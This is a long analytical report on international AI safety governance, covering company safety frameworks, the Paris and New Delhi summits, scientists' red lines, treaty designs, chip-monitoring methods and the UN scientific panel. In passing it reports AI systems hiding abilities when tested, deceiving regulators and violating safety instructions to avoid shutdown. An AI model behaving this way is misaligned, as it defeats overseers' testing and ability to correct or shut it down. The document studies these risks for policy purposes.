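By late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 companies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Six of the 20 signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had not published one, including all three Chinese companies.

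A company can publish a framework that promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores involve judgement, and the researchers, who worked at SaferAI, concede that low marks may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an unrealistic standard explains only part of the low scores.

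They judge the companies' work on alignment more harshly, calling the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because most companies described open research directions instead of safeguards. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow and still claim to have met their own.

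These scores cover what companies wrote, and there is less evidence about what they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, though Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to commission outside reviews. There is some reason for doubt, because four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but not all of them did so promptly. Six months later, three had yet to give Britain's safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

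*Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to safety frameworks and reproduces the list of revisions to one of Anthropic's. The company revised a threshold for sabotage and loss of control in June 2026 and again in July. It gave a short reason each time, in keeping with the Seoul promise to explain changes. But when the researchers collected the documents, the earlier versions were not on the hosting portal, so readers there could not check whether the threshold had become stricter or looser.

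Laws now cover part of what developers promised at Seoul. Stelling and colleagues point out that California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also requires its signatories to supply a framework. Developers outside both regimes still have only the promise they made at Seoul.

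Companies keep signing new pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on frontier responsibilities at the White House in autumn 2026. *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026) reports that it extends safety checks to outside audits and board oversight. In early December several developers, including Microsoft, agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" after a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Both pledges are too recent to have much of a record. All the companies named in these two reports are American, whereas the signatories of the Seoul commitments included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati organisations.

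### Paris without the United States and Britain

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-organiser. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives the number of countries as 61.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. Governments agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which refers to problems such as disinformation, not loss of control. They did not repeat the Bletchley wording on human intent, though they did not withdraw it either. They gave more space to ethical standards,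 calling for AI based on human rights and mentioning gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. They also covered jobs, energy use and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The United States gave no detailed reason, but Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Taken at face value, these objections are nearly opposite, since Britain found the statement too thin and the United States disliked its direction. Neither government mentioned alignment in its explanation.

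Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and are missing from the list of 58. Their absence probably matters less than that of the United States, whose government has the most direct power over the largest AI developers, or of Britain, which started the series of summits.

### New Delhi and the word "security"

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Published counts of the declaration's endorsers differ, mainly because governments kept joining. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 a few days later. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries, including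 the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, as well as the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development.

On risk, the governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safety" and "alignment" do not appear in the declaration. "Security" is a poor substitute because it usually means protection against attackers. An AI agent that evades its supervisors, or a lending model with the wrong goal, could still be very well protected against hackers.

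The declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, is no stronger on common ethical standards. It does not mention human rights, discrimination, privacy or human oversight, though it has a good deal on access, skills and the spread of useful applications.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text and already omits the word "safety". Delegates therefore did not drop the word as a last-minute concession in New Delhi. It may have been removed in earlier rounds, since the draft is labelled as revised.

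Companies also made new commitments at New Delhi, on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). These commitments deal with different problems from the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model.

### Whether growth weakened the safety language

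The safety language weakened after Seoul. "Safety" occurs 12 times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, four times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. Word counts are a crude measure, but comparing the clauses gives the same result. The ministers at Seoul agreed on a detailed description of how a model might escape control, and two years later governments only noted "potential security aspects".

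It is less clear that the growing number of countries caused this. The number did rise, from 27 for the ministers' text at Seoul to 58 at Paris and 90 at New Delhi. But the United States and Britain both changed governments between Seoul and Paris, and each host set its own agenda. Even Britain had different priorities by 2026, judging by the title of the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). Nor does the number of countries easily explain why the New Delhi text omits human rights, because UNESCO's much larger membership had adopted a recommendation that refers to them throughout. More likely, the organisers wanted a text that the United States, China and nearly everyone else would endorse within a few weeks, so they left out whatever might cause an argument.

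The organisers gave positive reasons for the wider agenda. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy, introduced the Paris summit as one about the future of societies that AI will transform. The press kit also calls for AI that serves everyone, under inclusive governance. techUK, a British industry association, described the New Delhi summit as a move from talking about governance to putting AI into practice, especially in the Global South.

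This is reasonable because most of the 90 countries have no company that trains frontier models. Their governments can do little about misalignment directly, but they can act on computing power, skills and languages. Before the summit, Britain presented a project that aims to make AI accessible in 40 African languages, for up to 700 million people. This would also contribute modestly to alignment, because a model that cannot process its users' language is unlikely to do what they intend.

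But this argument only justifies adding subjects, and the governments also removed misalignment. The ministers at Seoul covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in a single statement and still mentioned misalignment. The New Delhi Declaration has a section on secure and trusted AI, which could easily have included a sentence on human control.

### The safety report and the network of institutes

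The International AI Safety Report is one of two products of the early summits that have survived the change of agenda. Chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. An interim version appeared around the Seoul summit, a full edition followed before Paris, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out shortly before New Delhi. The report still covers loss of control as one of several kinds of risk, although the summit declarations no longer mention it.

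The report does not recommend policies. That makes it easier for governments that disagree on policy to support it, and also easier for them to ignore it. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU affirmed that they would use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report. (The Paris statement refers to a planned UN scientific panel instead.)

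The summits also produced a network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study their risks. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain launched the first institute around the time of Bletchley. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, governments said they wanted to link these bodies to share information about models, monitor incidents and develop tests together. The network began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

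The British and American institutes and the network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By February 2026 the network was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a notice by the US standards agency NIST that has this name in its web address.

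The Seoul text gave the network the aim of advancing "the science of AI safety", whereas the new name suggests a narrower job of measuring what models do. This change may matter less than it seems, because joint tests were always the most practical part of the plan and thresholds are useless without them. The British change had a clearer effect on ethics, since the government announced that its institute would not focus on bias. The institute still funds research on alignment, however, so the names are weak evidence of what work is being done. A bigger limitation is that the network cannot keep a model off the market, even if its tests show that the model evades oversight.

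### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva will be the longest gap in the series so far; Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley. The Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction in August 2026. It put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and plans to spend almost 6 million francs on organising the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

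Switzerland wants to emphasise the participation of all countries, including developing ones, and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practice. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, and said AI must be firmly anchored in human rights. Such wording would restore some of the ethical language missing from the New Delhi text. La Télé did not report loss of control among the threats he named, but Rösti was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries, not presenting the summit's agenda, so the agenda could still include it.

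## Scientists' proposals for red lines and treaties

Governments stopped mentioning misalignment in their summit texts after Seoul, but scientists had been writing about it for years and have continued. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The principles call for highly autonomous systems to keep to human values and for strict control of systems that can improve or copy themselves. They do not specify who should check a system, what would count as proof, or what should happen to a developer who ignored them. Later proposals have tried to fill these gaps.

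### The five red lines of Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, along with policy experts and some people from AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started them in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reproduces the statement from that first meeting. The scientists warned that future systems might "escape human control altogether" and that even aligned systems could destabilise existing institutions.

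The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known result. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed five limits:

1. **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
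3. **Weapons.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

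The limits on replication, power seeking and deception concern alignment in the narrow sense, while the limit on weapons mostly concerns misuse. The limit on cyberattacks covers both. The AI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face may have crossed that last limit, depending on how much damage counts as serious.

Most of these limits forbid an ability, which is stricter than forbidding an act. A model that could copy itself would violate the limit on replication even if it never did. The limit on power seeking covers only what a system does, and the word "unduly" is open to wide interpretation. The limit on deception protects the other four, because a regulator cannot trust a test if the model can hide its abilities.

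"Explicit human approval" could also become hard to apply. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". If a manager approves an automated laboratory once and it then produces ten generations of better models, it is unclear whether a human has approved the tenth.

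The Beijing scientists also proposed ways to enforce the limits. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, which would be a real penalty only if the largest markets agreed to impose it.

### From Venice to London

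In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked states for emergency agreements and for research into independent verification in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The version in the magazine Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines.

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt most directly with alignment. The scientists stated that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had mostly treated this as a future risk. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists three requests:

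- Developers of frontier AI should provide assurance that their systems are safe.
- Countries should commit to global red lines on behaviour that others can verify.
- Funders should invest in systems that are safe by design.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, is not a neutral source, since its head signed the statement. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed too, met a Chinese vice minister and the Communist Party's top official in Shanghai around that time. The scientists can evidently get meetings with senior officials in China, but the results are less clear because the official summaries do not specify which risks Hinton and the officials discussed.

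The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes its subject as AI-enabled attacks. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), lists loss of control near the end as one of the "risks ahead". The scientists expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities that would trigger testing and delay release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

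London therefore contributed less on alignment than Shanghai, but it may have been better diplomacy. China and the United States both have reason to fear criminals with powerful hacking tools, and either can say so without accusing the other of building unsafe models.

### What the Singapore Consensus agrees on

The Singapore Consensus is an agreement on what to research. It grew out of a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025, and its contributors include people from Tsinghua University, Google DeepMind and METR. It divides that research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The updated edition from Singapore's AI safety institute, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps assessment and development as its first two chapters and has a separate section on assessing the risk of losing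 control.

The chapter on development distinguishes validation from verification, which are easy to confuse. Validation, in the usual engineering sense, means checking whether the specification captures what people want, while verification means checking whether the system meets the specification. The bank's first loan model, with its faulty twelve-month measure, would pass verification but fail validation. Most methods for testing AI are much better at verification than at validation.

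The Consensus restricts nobody, so researchers from rival countries and companies could agree on it fairly easily. No states have signed it, and a developer can endorse all its research priorities and still release a model before the research is done. It does treat technical red lines and risk thresholds as subjects for study, which is useful because a treaty would need them.

### The Global Call and its deadline

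On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, the non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). It urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The call began with more than 200 prominent signatories and now has over 300, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed.

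The organisers offer examples of red lines but endorse none in particular. Some examples limit how AI is used, such as a ban on letting it launch nuclear weapons or generate child abuse material. Others limit the systems themselves, including a "termination principle" against building AI that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it gave governments nothing specific to accept or reject.

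The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rivals want to avoid disasters, and they point to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties of the Cold War. These treaties are fair examples of rivals cooperating, but weaker evidence that states could do so in 15 months. The organisers also count support generously. They list US Vice President JD Vance among leaders who favour binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his warning in Paris against excessive regulation.

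As of early December 2026, governments have announced no general agreement on red lines for AI. The organisers had hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse a first set, but the declaration there did not mention safety. The organisers also wanted the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July to define some. In the consultations before that meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The United States sent a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and growth.

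There are a few partial results, but none limits what a developer may build. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and according to the Call's organisers, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at their summit in 2026. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is a US institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has some interest in finding such signals. WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the same conference, likewise calls for AI to remain "always" under human control.

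### How a conditional treaty would work

Some researchers have gone further and outlined treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and recommends one of the more moderate designs, a "conditional" treaty under which companies may keep developing powerful models unless auditors find the risk unacceptable.

The trigger is the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (simple additions and multiplications). More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and it requires chips and electricity that others can detect. Under the treaty, national AI safety institutes would set the exact threshold and could revise it or add other measures.

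Suppose the institutes choose 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A company has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸. They reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the company plans to train for 60 days, the treaty applies, and the following happens:

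1. A safety institute or another public body tests the model at intervals during development. It gets access to the model's inner workings, so it does not have to rely on the answers an ordinary user would see.
2. The institute looks for dangers from misuse, malfunction and loss of control. It may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below set limits.
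3. Accredited private auditors check whether the company protects the model from theft, manages risks properly and has a good safety culture.
4. If the institute finds the risk unacceptable, the company's government must make sure that development pauses.
5. Cloud providers verify who their large customers are and report how much computation they use. Other governments check the reports against chip sales, satellite images and inspections.

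The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider it effective only if both the United States and China join. Covering military models would make it much harder to persuade them to join, since few defence ministries would want to admit inspectors.

### Stricter and looser designs

Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation is stricter. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only an international laboratory could develop models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a looser starting point, a framework convention with nine possible protocols covering both the risks of AI and the sharing of its benefits.

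| | Conditional treaty | Bilge's draft | Cass-Beggs's framework convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threshold that safety institutes set and revise | 10²³ operations | Risk above a "tolerable" level |
| Who may build above it | Any developer, subject to audits | A joint international laboratory | A joint international laboratory |
| When development must stop | When an institute finds the risk unacceptable | At 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations | At "unacceptable" risk, until adequate safeguards exist |
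| The company with 10,000 chips | Faces audits if it trains for more than 29 days | Must stop after about seven hours | Depends on how the parties define the levels |

Compliance with Bilge's draft is easier to check, because inspectors only have to establish how much computation a developer used. The draft would also remove much of the pressure to race, since no company could gain an advantage by training above the limit. But a fixed number is a crude measure of danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. The threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering models with that ability. The joint laboratory would also need the trust of every major power. Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt such a laboratory from their treaty.

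The framework convention is best suited to changing science, since states can tighten one protocol without reopening the rest. Its weakness is delay, as the Council of Europe's treaty has shown. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favour this approach, therefore recommend listing the protocols at the outset, with deadlines for negotiating them. The deadlines would put some pressure on governments, but governments could still miss them, as CEN and CENELEC missed theirs.

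Other researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues think any new treaty is infeasible for now and would rather strengthen existing standards, summits and institutions. Their forecast has held up well so far, but that doesn't mean the existing measures are enough.

### What inspectors could check today

To enforce any of these designs, states would have to know who owns the advanced chips, which training runs cross the threshold, whether auditors tested the same model that the company later used, and whether a paused run has really stopped. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical methods by how close they are to use. Five of them monitor what chips are doing:

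| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Misses private data centres and customers who use several providers | Usable now |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise | Usable now if the provider cooperates |
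| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | Customers can split orders between providers or countries | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | That a site is running a large cluster | Cannot by itself tell AI training from climate simulation | Usable now for rough detection |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | No working prototype | Needs research and development |

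The classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but most of their alarms could be false if secret training runs are rare. Suppose 20 of 2,000 large jobs are secret training runs, and the software is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It would flag 19 of the secret runs and 99 innocent jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide where to look first, but they could hardly accuse a government on that basis.

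Chip meters would be much more useful because they would also work outside cooperative clouds. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, plus another four years to deploy them widely. If work began now, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the few manufacturers that could install the meters today may have lost their dominance.

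Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. He thinks the goal should be hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. That standard is sensible, but it still requires inspectors who can visit the site and governments that will act on what they find.

US restrictions on chip exports to China also create a political problem. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, complains in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that some countries use export controls to gain a strategic advantage. A Chinese official could easily see location tracking in American-designed chips as a way to tighten those controls. An international inspectorate might reduce that suspicion, which is partly why Scholefield and colleagues suggest one.

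### Whether anyone can measure alignment

Even a perfect chip meter would only count operations and could not show what goal a model had learned. The most serious objection to treaties about alignment is that nobody can yet measure alignment well enough to write it into law. The evidence for this objection is strong. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's results, and testers cannot foresee every way a system might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

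Scholefield and colleagues accept all of this and offer several replies. Their treaty contains no definition of alignment. The computation threshold determines only which models need scrutiny, and the institutes then weigh whatever evidence exists and update their methods as the science improves. Audits of security and management add protection that does not depend on understanding the model. Scholefield and colleagues also report researcher Luca Righetti's proposal to design tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

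These replies work fairly well for dangerous abilities. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But the first claim assumes that the model is trying to pass. If it can recognise a test and hide its abilities, failing is weak evidence that it is safe. The Shanghai scientists were worried about this kind of deception, which a good safety culture at the company would not rule out.

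Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a stricter treaty, would make developers responsible for showing that their models are safe, ideally by explaining how the models reach their conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can give such an explanation yet and would accept broader risk assessments in practice. If governments required the explanation now, it would amount to a ban on large models.

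The conditional treaty is ambiguous about what happens when the institutes are unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. In one sentence, Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to "be convinced" that it does not, and in the next they require a pause if the institutes determine that it does. An unsure institute would stop the model under the first rule but let it continue under the second. Today's tests would often leave institutes unsure, so states would have to settle this before signing.

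They would also have to agree on whose judgement counts. The most revealing tests require deep access to a model, which exposes trade secrets, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other countries would then have to accept its results. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong wants scientists to develop independent checks that do not expose a model's weights, but thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics. If the American institute cleared an American model and Chinese experts doubted the result, the conditional treaty would give nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

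## The United Nations General Assembly

In 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, again by consensus. In November 2026 one of its committees split 79 to 57 over a draft supporting the panel and the meeting. None of these texts is binding, as a treaty would be.

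| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote |
| 1 July 2024 | China-led resolution on building countries' AI capacity | No vote |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, setting up the panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
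| November 2026 | Russia's draft on AI governance (committee stage) | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |

All five decisions concern civilian AI. Autonomous weapons have resolutions of their own.

### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States, under President Biden, drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It defines such systems with a long list of adjectives, including human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and privacy-preserving. Most of these repeat terms the OECD and UNESCO had already adopted. The strongest clause calls on states not to use AI systems that are "impossible to operate" within human rights law or that pose "undue" risks to human rights.

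The word "impossible" makes the test hard to meet. For example, a bank whose lending model gives lower scores to everyone in certain districts could operate it lawfully after removing the postcodes, so only the words about undue risks might cover it, and the resolution does not define "undue". In clauses that fit this case better, states encouraged one another to reduce bias in datasets, tell people about automated decisions, explain those decisions and have humans review them. These clauses apply only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

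The resolution covers narrow alignment mainly through its clauses on testing systems before use and on letting users report incidents. Its preamble lists risks such as discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious actors, but not people losing control of AI, although the United States and China had both accepted wording on that risk at Bletchley less than five months earlier. Munoz Tellez (2024) complained in the commentary *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* that the text recognised some risks, "though not sufficiently". Writing for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, she was thinking partly of much more capable systems that might take control.

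China introduced the second resolution in July. According to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), it resolves to close the AI divides between and within countries, above all by increasing the capabilities of developing countries. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) also quotes a call for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". The call was probably aimed at US restrictions on chip exports.

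Both texts passed without a vote, partly because each side had included what the other countries wanted. In the first operative paragraph of the American resolution, states promise to bridge the AI divide, which is also the main subject of the Chinese one. The American text also includes technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company is required to transfer anything. The United States could easily accept the Chinese text's call for a fair business environment because it did not require lifting any export controls.

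Both sponsors also did a lot of diplomatic work. The American draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, not including China or Russia. When it was adopted ten days later, more than 120 other states backed it, UN News (2024) reported. China held four rounds of consultations, and Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reported more than 140 co-sponsors. Xinhua describes these countries as "saying yes", but the resolution was adopted without a vote. Neither text imposed duties that a government could avoid by opposing it, and an opponent would have had to explain why it was against helping poorer countries.

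### How the panel and the Dialogue came about

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In it they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it, but left the details to later negotiations, which took most of a year. CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy, notes in *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that the June 2025 draft contained fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions. CADE does not attribute this to any one government, but cutting contested details is a common way to reach consensus.

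Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the final terms for the panel. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish a summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel can report that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of agent, but it cannot tell states to ban it.

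The resolution contains several safeguards for the panel's independence. Experts must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest, no more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The Secretary-General proposes the list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints it. Governments do not have to approve the panel's reports, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI panel can therefore write more frankly, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never accepted it.

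The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society that lasts at most two days a year. Its subjects include safe AI, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary, which was the only prescribed result of the first Dialogue. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

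The resolution gave neither body its own budget. The UN Secretariat has to support them within existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. An AI developer could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses its products. Disclosure helps but doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

The main negotiating groups praised the outcome for different reasons. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and stressed capacity-building, sovereignty and a real part in decisions. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups. The United States let the resolution pass.

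### The vote on the 40 experts

Six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI after recorded vote* reported that the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two. Paraguay cast the other vote against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

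The Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) described the vote to appoint the panel's members as a vote on establishing the panel. Legally the panel had existed since August, but it would have had no members without the appointments. The result was lopsided, but 72 of the 193 member states did not take part, so the 117 that voted in favor were about 61% of the membership.

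The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and the other 34 countries, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have one each. The Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The United States voted against the appointments, but two Americans helped write the panel's first report.

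### What the panel found about alignment

That report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July and addresses alignment far more directly than anything governments have adopted at the UN. The panel sees an alignment concern wherever an AI system's behaviour diverges from "human goals and values", and counts bias, deception by AI, flattery of users and loss of control among the main ones. In this wide sense of the term, the lending model that favoured loans with no early payments and the one that marked down whole districts would both be misaligned.

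The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It also concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

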